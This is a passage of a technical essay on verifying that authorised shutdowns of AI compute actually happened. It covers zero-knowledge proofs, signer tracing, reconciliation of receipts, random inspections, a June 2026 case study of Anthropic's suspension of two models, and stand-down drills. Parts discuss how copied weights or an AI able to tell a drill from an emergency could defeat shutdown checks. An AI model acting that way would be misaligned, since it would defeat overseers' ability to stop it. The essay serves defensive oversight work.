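An order to stop hall 3 gives 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, so it complies. An order to stop hall 4 gives 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, so it does not. The four signature checks translate similarly but need far more equations, because checking one signature involves hundreds of steps with very large numbers.

In many systems, the prover then encodes all the values as polynomials (formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 7) and publishes a commitment to them. Hashing the commitment gives the point at which the polynomials are tested, so the prover cannot choose a convenient one. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. With 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing. To keep the private input hidden, the prover mixes in random numbers before committing.

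Gabbay's certificate contains the proof, the action and its public inputs. It also identifies the policy, the compiler version and the settings of the proof system, so a court could later establish exactly which rules the company had proved it followed. The proposal is mathematical and does not include working software. Gabbay leaves to future work a practical compiler, measurements of the computing resources needed to generate proofs, templates for common policies and independent review.

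Two narrower prototypes exist. In the one built by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, a single AI agent proves that it knows the secret behind its public identifier and that its private attributes permit a particular plan. This prototype does not handle a quorum. Wei and colleagues designed theirs for simple industrial devices, such as a relay in an electrical substation. The device only has to check a proof, and checking took about 15 milliseconds on the test server. The operator can change the policy without updating the device's software.

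The second design might suit a power controller in a data centre, but each proof took about 14 or 28 seconds to make. The computer that makes the proofs could also fail during an emergency. It seems safer to let the controller act on ordinary signatures and produce the proof afterwards.

### When the method is worth its cost

If the authorisers are willing to be named, a company needs only ordinary signatures. Three Ed25519 signatures take up 192 bytes. Mysten Labs' *Verify/Ed25519 (History)* reports that checking one takes 56 microseconds, so checking three takes less than a fifth of a millisecond. The proof in *ZK-ACE* (2026), an authorisation design for blockchains, is about 339 KiB long, more than 5,000 times the size of one signature. ZK-ACE needs this proof only when someone opens an account, and the account can then use ordinary signatures for each transfer.

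Hiding the names protects signers' anonymity better when the registry is large. Five authorisers can form only ten groups of three, and anyone who learns that two of them were on a flight at 10:00 knows that the other three signed. A registry of 50 officials from several countries allows 19,600 groups of three.

Whoever computes the proof still sees the names. Wei and colleagues point out that an outside server can compute the proof without being able to forge an authorisation, but whoever runs the server would learn who had tried to use the system. They suggest dividing the work among several servers if this matters.

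The authorisers could generate the slow proof in advance. *zk-X509* (2026) describes a way to prove that someone holds an existing identity certificate without revealing their identity. Generating the proof takes about five minutes on an ordinary processor, but only has to be done once per certificate. An authoriser could similarly prove that a new, anonymous key belongs to someone in the registry, then use that key to sign shutdown orders in the ordinary way. The registry would have to prevent anyone from enrolling more than one such key, and outsiders could still tell when the same key had signed several orders.

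An anonymous key also needs an anonymous revocation check. *ShadowPath* (2026) proves a credential's status without identifying the credential, and its smallest reported proof is 484 bytes.

Opening selected entries of a Merkle tree is often enough for confidential documents. The company could put each of the order's six fields in a small tree and have the authorisers sign the root. It could then show a foreign government the target, action and issue time, with three hashes for each, and keep the reason hidden. The company would need to add a long random number to each field before hashing it, so that nobody could find a hidden field's contents by guessing.

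This cheaper method can reveal an entry or hide it, but cannot prove anything about an entry that stays hidden. Suppose a regulator wants proof that each server's power use fell by at least 95% at 10:04, but the earlier readings are a trade secret. The company puts all 100 pairs of meter readings in a tree, and the regulator picks ten at random to open. If four servers kept running, the chance of picking at least one of them is

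1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.35.

Opening 50 pairs raises the chance to 94% but reveals half the secret readings. A zero-knowledge proof could cover all 100 pairs without revealing any readings, so this is one of the better uses for such a proof.

### Proving 100 order receipts

Suppose each of the 100 servers signs an order receipt, and the company wants to replace the receipts with one proof that all 100 signatures are valid. Signature checks tend to take up most of the computation in such a proof. *Execution Proof Performance Report*, which analyses a program for the Anoma blockchain project, attributes about 62% of the computing steps to them.

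*Benchmarks Report* gives times for ECDSA, another common signature scheme, on an Apple M1 computer. The third column scales these times up to 100 receipts:

| Proof system | Proving one signature check | Proving 100, if time grows in proportion | Proof size for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miden | 0.35 seconds | 35 seconds | 63.5 KB |
| Barretenberg | 1.14 seconds | 1 minute 54 seconds | 15.8 KB |
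| ProveKit | 2.35 seconds | 3 minutes 55 seconds | roughly 390–610 KB |

On a computer that rents for a dollar an hour, even the slowest of these would cost about seven cents. Writing and auditing the program would cost far more. Proving has also become faster. zkSecurity reported that 50 signature checks in an earlier contest took about ten minutes on a consumer device, or 12 seconds each.

The scaled figures are rough. *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* found that when a program repeats the same operation, proving time grows almost in proportion to the number of repetitions. But some systems round a program's length up to the next power of two, which is why the policies of Wei and colleagues took about 14 or 28 seconds to prove. A hundred checks in one proof could also exceed the test computer's 16 GB of memory. Ed25519 would give different times because it uses a different curve and hash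 function.

The choice of proof system can matter far more than any of this. Starknet's *Benchmarks Report* (2025) gives times for 32,768 repetitions of a basic elliptic-curve step. One signature check needs very roughly 256 of these steps, so the test represents about 128 checks. The test took 28 seconds in S-two, 94 minutes in SP1 and more than four hours in OpenVM. StarkWare, the company behind Starknet, makes S-two, and the test includes no results for special circuits that could speed up this step in the other systems. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak caution in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (2026) that published benchmarks often compare different workloads and hardware.

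A proof of this kind saves almost nothing for 100 receipts. The 100 signatures total 6,400 bytes, and a verifier can check them directly in about 6 milliseconds. All three proofs in the table are larger than the signatures. Barretenberg's takes about 33 milliseconds to check. Miden's takes less than one, but saving five milliseconds hardly justifies 35 seconds of proving.

Even 100,000 signatures would fill only 6.4 MB and take about six seconds to check, while proving them with Barretenberg would take one such computer about 32 hours. A short proof is easier to justify if the receipts are confidential or the verifier is a small device with little memory. Wei and colleagues note that extra computation can compress a proof to 256 bytes.

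### Errors behind a valid proof

A proof about 100 order receipts remains valid even if the servers signed them and then kept computing. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández similarly distinguish authorisation from execution. A proof made before an action cannot control what a machine does next, so they call for separate evidence such as remote attestation.

The policy may also be wrong. If the programmer leaves out the check that the three positions are different, one authoriser can use the same signature three times. Anyone reading an order with ordinary signatures would notice the repetition, but a zero-knowledge proof hides it, so outsiders need to audit the policy and the compiler before anyone relies on them. A more obscure error can occur when systems use shortcuts to read identity tokens, which may let a dishonest prover misrepresent a token by inserting special characters. Wei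 and colleagues avoided this by using a standard program to read the tokens.

Proof systems can have flaws. If someone found a way to prove false statements in the system that Wei and colleagues use, every device that accepts its proofs would need an urgent update. Wei and colleagues describe their code as unaudited. Six of the 15 systems in *Benchmarks Report* offer 96 to 100 bits of security instead of the usual 128. Breaking 96 bits would take about 2⁹⁶ attempts, which is far beyond any attacker today but leaves a smaller margin against future advances.

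Groth16, the proof system in Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's prototype, also needs a trusted set-up. It saves space by fixing the test point in advance and keeping it hidden. Anyone who knows the secret numbers used in the set-up can forge proofs of false statements, for example that three authorisers signed when none did. Several organisations can generate the numbers together, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys its part. A witnessed ceremony like ICANN's would suit this, but every change to the policy program requires a new set-up.

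PLONK, another system, can reuse one set-up for many programs. In ShadowPath's tests, it took about 12 times as long as Groth16 to make a proof, and its proof was 1,352 bytes, compared with 484 for Groth16. Systems based only on hash functions, such as the one in ZK-ACE, need no trusted set-up and should resist quantum computers, but their proofs are much larger.

A future quantum computer might be able to forge the smaller proofs, which matters if a court examines a proof decades later. The company can reduce this risk by entering the proof in the countersigned log at the time of the shutdown, as long as the log's signatures remain secure.

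### Letting a court name the signers

If the signers are completely anonymous, nobody can question them about a shutdown that turns out to be corrupt. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, describe a compromise called TAPS. The public can check that enough members of a group signed, but only someone with a secret tracing key can identify which ones. According to *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023), TAPS also hides the threshold from the public, so a verifier would need another way to learn that the company requires three signatures.

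A company could build a similar feature into its own proof. It would encrypt the names of the three signers with a court's public key and also prove that the encrypted names belong to the keys that signed the order. The court could then decrypt the names in a dispute. Unlike the sealed list from a FROST coordinator, this list could not be false as long as the registry links each key to the right person.

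A clerk who copied the tracing key could secretly identify every signer and sell the names to a government that wanted revenge. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises TAPS for leaving tracing unrestrained, and proposes a scheme in which hidden witnesses oversee it. A simpler safeguard would be to split the key among five judges, require three of them to agree before any name is revealed, and enter each request in the countersigned log. No judge or clerk could then trace a signer alone, though the log would not reveal a secret agreement among three judges.

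Authorisers also need protection from false accusations. *Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices* (2019) sets out security requirements for a related type of signature, in which a group manager can identify the signer. One requirement, non-frameability, is that even the manager cannot produce a signature that traces to a member who did not make it. This is especially important when the manager is a government with an interest in the outcome.

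Encrypted names stay in the log for as long as the log exists, so a thief who obtained the court's key ten years later could identify every past signer. The court could limit the damage by using a new key each year and destroying the old one when the time for bringing a case has passed.

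## What a verifier can conclude

A regulator examining the 10:00 shutdown might receive an order with three signatures, a countersigned log, about a hundred order receipts and a file of meter readings. These records can all be genuine and still not support the company's claim that the servers stopped. Abak sets out a procedure for comparing such records and calls it reconciliation.

The procedure counts instructions, so suppose that the cluster manager turned the authorisers' order into 100 instructions, one for each server and each with its own identifier. In this example, every server should have answered with a signed order receipt. The manager is the issuer, and each server is an enforcement point.

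### From records to verdicts

The regulator works through nine steps:

1. Fix the rules: which keys to trust, which instructions to count, what period to cover, and a cut-off time for records, here 12:00.
2. Read every record, and keep a count of the damaged ones instead of discarding them.
3. Check each record in its own terms, for example a signature against the registry of keys, or a log receipt against the log's root.
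4. Group the valid records by identifier.
5. Compare the hashes within each group, and check whether each record comes from the issuer's side or the receiver's.
6. Give every instruction exactly one delivery verdict.
7. Sort every order receipt as matched, duplicate, invalid or orphaned. An orphaned receipt answers no instruction on the list.
8. Report enforcement and effect separately from delivery.
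9. Publish the counts, exclusions and limitations, so that someone else can repeat the work.

Fixing the rules at the start prevents anyone from fitting them to the results. If two receipts arrive at 12:20, a company that has already seen them will want a cut-off of 12:30. The verifier checks each record individually before comparing them because combining records cannot make a weak one stronger.

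Abak requires at least seven delivery verdicts. In the example, they come out like this:

| Verdict | When it applies | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A valid receipt has the same identifier and hash as the instruction | 96 |
| Explicit failure | Someone recorded that a delivery attempt failed | 0 |
| Unconfirmed | No matching receipt had arrived by the cut-off | 2 |
| Substitution | The receipt has the right identifier but a different hash | 1 |
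| Conflict | Valid records contradict each other and the rules cannot settle it | 0 |
| Invalid | The instruction or a required record is malformed or fails its own check | 0 |
| Indeterminate | The evidence is inadequate for some other reason | 1 |

Servers 17 and 63 sent nothing. Server 82 returned a receipt for altered content, which told the server to finish its current job before stopping. Server 58's receipt names a signing key that the regulator cannot find in her copy of the registry. Abak's draft allows the rules to class an unresolved key as indeterminate or invalid, but never as confirmed.

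The two servers with missing receipts are the easiest to misread. The company may want to count them as successes because nobody reported a problem, and a critic may want to count them as failures. Suppose 1% of instructions never arrive and 1% of receipts are lost on the way back. Out of 10,000 instructions, 100 never arrive, and another 99 arrive but their receipts are lost. If a receipt is missing, the chance that the instruction arrived is therefore about 50%.

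Abak reserves "explicit failure" for a positive record, such as a gateway's report that it rejected the message. Such a record covers only one attempt, since a second copy may have arrived by another route. A missed deadline alone leaves the verdict at "unconfirmed". If server 17's receipt arrives at 15:00, the regulator can repeat the procedure with a later cut-off and change the verdict, but the noon report should remain available.

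The regulator can state that 96 of the 100 servers received the exact instruction by noon, provided that nobody else had those servers' keys. If she needs a one-word result, the rules can define "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive". A pass requires success on all 100 instructions, and a fail requires at least one positive sign of failure. The altered instruction on server 82 is such a sign, so the result is a fail. Without it, the result would be inconclusive.

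The company cannot wait until noon to deal with the other four. Abak forbids anyone to treat an unresolved safety instruction as delivered, but lets the operator decide whether to retry, call for help or fall back on something safer. In the example, the company would be sensible to cut the power to all four servers immediately. Abak warns that an attacker could suppress receipts to provoke this response. That objection is serious when the instruction is a minor restriction on a service people need, but cutting the power does little harm when the servers were supposed to stop anyway.

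### Why delivery is not enough

Suppose that 94 of the 96 confirmed servers also reported, just before switching off, that they had applied the instruction. One of the other two refused it because its clock was six minutes fast. The other sent a receipt but no outcome, so the regulator has to record its enforcement as unknown. With the four servers that had delivery problems, that makes six that did not report stopping.

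At 10:15 a meter on the servers' circuit reads 21 kW. At the rates used earlier, this could be two servers at full power, or one at full power and five idle. Those servers could be among the six, but a server that reported stopping and then hung would also add to the reading. The regulator can conclude that most of the load has gone, but she cannot tell which servers are still drawing power or whether any of them is computing.

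Different evidence would close each gap. For servers 17 and 63, a network tap might show whether the instruction crossed their links. The copies stored by the manager and by server 82 could show where the content changed, and a dated copy of the registry might identify server 58's key. None of this would show that the servers stopped. For that, the regulator needs a meter on each server's power supply or an inspector in the hall. Either would show whether all 100 servers had stopped, even if the gaps in the delivery records remained.

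### AIREP's result states

AIREP, the record format that Abak designed, comes with software that does a similar comparison. For each check, it returns one of five states:

- "Satisfied" means that the records supplied meet the condition.
- "Failure" means that they do not, or that a record reports a failure.
- "Missing" means that a required record is absent.
- "Not evaluated" means that an invalid, unresolved or ambiguous record prevents the check.
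- "Indeterminate" means that the information does not settle on one answer.

The overall result is "failure" if any check fails. Otherwise it is "incomplete" if any check is missing, not evaluated or indeterminate, and "satisfied" only if every check succeeds.

An unsigned record can still satisfy a check. AIREP checks a record's format and hash before including it in the comparison, and reports separately whether a trusted key signed it. Server 58's receipt could therefore satisfy the delivery check while remaining in the lowest class, AIREP-Core, whose records anyone could have forged. The verifier has to consider both results together.

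AIREP also compares the hash of the authorised action with the hash of the action the machine reports carrying out. The comparison could expose a server that received "stop" and recorded "pause", but not one that received "stop", paused, and recorded "stop".

Nearly all the tests come from Abak himself. His draft comes with 12 bundles, and he reports that all 54 commands in the validation run for AIREP's September test release succeeded on his own machine. That release, unlike the previous one, includes a component that produces records. He also wrote 11 artificial scenarios based on the public code of Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research. They include an instruction that nobody carried out and an action that differed from the authorised one.

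One outsider, Joel Hillier of Certisyn, has tested the current format by writing his own program for checking AIREP records. It gave the expected answer in 17 of 18 cases. In the other case, the answer sheet listed the signature as passing, but Hillier's program stopped before checking it because the signing key had been revoked. Abak attributes the mismatch to a mistake in the answer sheet, which seems right, since there is little reason to check a signature once its key has been rejected. Hillier received the expected answers with the test cases, so the test was not blind.

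### From evidence to conclusions

The following table gives the most that each kind of evidence can support by itself, once it has passed its own checks:

| Evidence | Strongest justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| Three valid signatures on an order | Three registered keys signed exactly this order |
| The order in a log head with five witness signatures | The order existed by the time of those signatures |
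| A message service's reply of "queued" | The message service accepted the message |
| A server's order receipt | Whoever held the server's key had the exact instruction |
| A server's "applied" report | Whoever held the server's key claims that the server obeyed |
| A remote attestation report | The machine had loaded the software listed in the report |
| Two TPM quotes | The TPM had no power for at least the calculated time |
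| A sealed meter reading zero on the servers' own supply | The servers on that circuit had no power during the period measured |
| A working tap that counts no traffic | Nothing crossed that link |
| Proof that nobody issued a licence | Chips that enforce licences had only their remaining allowance |
| A failed request from a customer | That customer could not reach the service at that moment |
| A zero-knowledge proof | The stated condition holds for the data behind the proof |

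To conclude that an authorised order stopped the servers, a verifier needs evidence from several of these rows and a link between them. The instructions should contain the hash of the signed order, and the receipts should contain the hashes of the instructions. If the load disappears within seconds of the servers' "applied" reports, a chance power failure is an unlikely explanation, but the timing is much weaker evidence if the meter's clock may be five minutes out.

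### Is this the whole record?

The company could turn 96 successes out of 100 into 96 out of 96 by leaving four servers off the list. Abak therefore allows a claim of completeness only for a bounded population, a closed list that others can reconstruct from a rule, a period, a cut-off and an expected number of instructions. Every instruction must appear under exactly one verdict, and the totals must add up:

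100 = 96 confirmed + 0 explicit failures + 2 unconfirmed + 1 substitution + 0 conflicts + 0 invalid + 1 indeterminate.

The order receipts need a separate count. Suppose that the regulator holds 101 of them. Ninety-six match, two are duplicates, and one answers an instruction that does not appear on the company's list. The receipts from servers 58 and 82 make up the rest. Abak's four classes have no obvious place for server 82's receipt, which is well formed but has the wrong content, so the rules should settle this in advance. If they class both as invalid, the count is

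101 = 96 matched + 1 orphaned + 2 duplicate + 2 invalid.

The orphaned receipt may be the most important record in the file, because it suggests that the manager sent an instruction to a 101st server that the company never declared. A regulator who looked up only the 100 listed identifiers would have missed this receipt.

The arithmetic cannot show that the original list was correct. In the example, the signed order fixes the number at 100 because it names the servers by serial number, and the regulator could compare the serial numbers with purchase records or an earlier inspection. If nobody supplies a list of intended targets, AIREP returns "not evaluated" for coverage as a whole, even when every individual server passes verification. Abak acknowledges that AIREP's software does not yet fully implement the accounting rule in his draft.

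Developers of commercial systems have run into the same problem. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe software that keeps a signed ledger of decisions about what AI agents may do, four-fifths of which is running in private pilots. They warn that a set of records can be incomplete even if every record in it passes its checks. An export from the ledger must state what period it covers and whether it is complete, and if the software cannot tell, it must report the export as incomplete. They admit that their own software got this wrong before they fixed it.

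Oswal and Cadeddu also explain why a list compiled from participants is likely to be too short. Identity checks, permissions and records all begin when an agent presents itself, so they miss any agent that never does. They also miss a server outside the cluster manager's control, because it will receive no instruction and return no receipt.

### What a random inspection adds

An inspector can look for stragglers without relying on receipts. Suppose that 5 of the 100 servers are still running and the inspector examines 20 at random. The chance of missing all five is

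(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so the chance of finding at least one is about 0.68. It would take 45 inspections to raise this to 95%. If only one server is running, 20 inspections find it one time in five.

Several servers could still be running even if the sample is clean. If the regulator inspects 20 servers and finds none running, it can rule out 13 or more running servers with 95% confidence, but not 12. Twelve servers have 96 accelerators, enough to do a lot of computation.

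She could use the receipts to better choose which servers to inspect. If the inspector examines the four servers with delivery problems and then 16 of the other 96 at random, he is certain to find a straggler if any of those four is running. If all five stragglers are instead among the confirmed servers, his chance of finding one falls from 0.68 to about 0.61. That seems a good trade-off, because the four are more likely than the others to be still running.

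These figures apply if the inspector chooses at random, the operator cannot predict the choice, the inspector can recognise a running server, and nobody switches servers off and on during the visit.

### A stopped cluster and a running model

Even perfect evidence about all 100 servers covers only those servers. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. One server in the example has 640 GB of accelerator memory, so a model with 500 GB of weights would fit on a single similar machine in another city.

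Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements into checking that declared computing is what its owner claims and that there is no undeclared computing. Undeclared computing may take place in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Verifiers can cover known sites with meters and taps, but they cannot install these at sites they have not found. For hidden sites, the more promising methods rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

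Those methods may find a large secret project more easily than a stray copy. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Eight chips running a copied model fall far below that scale, and their electricity use would not stand out in an ordinary office building.

In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary practices for AI incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies single out two dangers, the copying of model weights and the running of a model without monitoring. If a company logged the location of every copy of the weights and the person responsible for it, a verifier would at least have a definite list of copies to check. The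 log would omit stolen copies, however, and it could not be complete once a developer had published the weights.

Work that the system has already passed on can also continue after a shutdown. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not stop the payment. The article also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to stop the agents' own programs and also cut their links to the machines that run their models.

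A conclusion should therefore claim no more than its evidence supports. Meters and inspectors can support the claim "These 100 servers stopped at 10:04." The claim "The company's declared sites stopped running the model" requires a list of those sites and the same evidence from each. The methods in the table cannot prove the claim "The model is no longer running anywhere."

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

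On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Although the letter was an export control and not an instruction to stop named machines, the case is a useful test because a government gave an order, a company took a service offline, and outsiders had to work out what had happened.

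Evidence of the decision and the order came slowly. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Just Security pointed out that the government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but Axios reported that the White House sent it. Bloomberg News also saw a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes part of it.

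Members of Congress were not much better informed. Six days after the order, four of them wrote to Lutnick on the basis of "publicly available accounts" and asked him to confirm what kind of order it was and which laws it relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government confirmed the order in its own name on 30 June, when Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

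By July, an outsider could establish that someone in authority had decided, that the Commerce Department had drawn up an order, and that the order had left the department. These facts do not show whether the order was lawful. Mayer Brown says the department's claim of jurisdiction over an AI model is novel, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. According to S&P Global (2026), an under secretary later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

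The main evidence that Anthropic received the letter is the company's own account. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of arrival as 5:21 p.m. Neither side published a hash of the letter, so nobody outside could check that Anthropic received the same text the department sent. Either side could have published a hash of the letter combined with a long random number that same day, without revealing any of its text.

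The evidence that Anthropic applied the order also comes from Anthropic, which stated on 12 June that it was removing access for all users. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, so Anthropic was not the only enforcement point. AWS lists separate regional addresses for the model as well as a global one. In a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notice is good evidence that Anthropic made the request, but not that Amazon had finished carrying it out.

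The best evidence of the shutdown's effect came from a customer, the software developer Simon Willison (2026). He wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute and recorded the time of each reply. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern Time. A minute later, the script received an error indicating that the model was unavailable. Willison lost access about four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

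Willison's record also shows why the announcement of a shutdown is poor evidence that it has taken effect. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status notice, dated 12:50 a.m. on 13 June. If that is Coordinated Universal Time, as seems likely, the notice went up at 8:50 p.m. in Washington, more than an hour before Willison lost access. Anthropic may have been cutting off customers in stages, but a verifier who took the time of the notice as the time of the shutdown would have been wrong about at least one customer.

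Customers of the software company GitLab used Fable 5 through its chat tool. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that everyone who selected the model on GitLab.com received an error. This evidence covers many more users than Willison's script, but it also shows only that requests from outside failed.

None of these observations shows that any accelerator stopped. Anthropic could have kept running the models for internal work or given the same chips other jobs, and the order did not forbid every internal use. The company certainly kept the weights. On 26 June the government allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic planned to begin restoring general access on 1 July.

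Independent observers in several countries could easily have collected better evidence of the loss of access by running scripts like Willison's on ordinary accounts, through both Anthropic and Amazon, and signing the results. To show that the machines had stopped running the models, Anthropic would have needed evidence from inside its data centres and Amazon's.

### Several witnesses and one dashboard

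A reader who looked up the June suspension could have found Anthropic's statement, its status notice, IsDown's copy of the notice and dozens of news reports. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic describing its own actions, because IsDown copied the status page and many of the reports quoted the statement. Willison's script provided independent evidence because it tested the service directly.

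Suppose an engineer, an auditor and a government inspector in a control room all watch the same dashboard, and each signs a statement that the servers have stopped. If the dashboard wrongly shows a stop in 5% of cases, all three statements will be wrong in 5% of cases. If the three witnesses had instead read separate meters, each wrong 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be wrong in only about one in 8,000 cases.

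The three signatures prove that the dashboard showed grey, so the company could not later deny it. As evidence that the servers stopped, they count as one observation, even though the signers have separate keys and employers.

Before counting witnesses, a verifier should trace each statement back to the instrument it relies on. Two meters may send their readings through the same computer, or two cameras may get their timestamps from the same clock. Each observer's signed statement could list the instrument, its owner and the route the reading took, which would expose most shared sources with little extra work.

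### Stand-down drills

A company can find many of these weaknesses before an emergency by holding a stand-down drill. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines the drill as a test of whether an agent told to stop can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything. It says the drill must test agents working as a team, and cites the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents that were supposed to work separately.

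Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for a network operator. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Someone else then checks whether the queued actions stopped, whether the agent's credentials still work, whether the tasks it delegated have ended, and whether the logs captured all of this. Tsipursky says a green light on a dashboard is not enough and recommends an outside evaluator.

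The practices published by NIST, NSA and CISA also call for drills and external auditors. Operators should check that monitoring, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* asks military programmes to demonstrate under stress that they can revoke an AI system's authority in every process it has delegated work to, with independent records to confirm the result.

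These proposals mainly test whether the system stops. A drill can also test whether the evidence would expose a failure. In the running example, an outside organiser could secretly hold back two receipts, alter one instruction, remove one key from the registry copy, and leave one server computing after it has reported that it stopped. The regulator then carries out the full procedure. She should arrive at 96, 2, 1 and 1 for delivery, and the meter should show her that a server is still computing. If she reports 100 successful shutdowns, the evidence system has failed, even if 99 servers stopped as planned.

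Some faults only appear when the power goes off. The network tap may share a power supply with the servers, or the last reports may never leave the building because the manager shut down the network switch first. A drill that only simulates the power cut would miss both, so the company should occasionally cut the power for real, perhaps to one rack at a time.

Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Building that record takes five years at one drill every three months. The estimate also assumes that an emergency resembles a drill, which is doubtful if an intruder is interfering or if an AI system can tell the two apart. Unannounced drills are closer to real emergencies. The company should also repeat the drill whenever it changes the cluster manager, the meters or the registry, because a success in March is weak evidence about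 October if engineers have moved half the servers in between.
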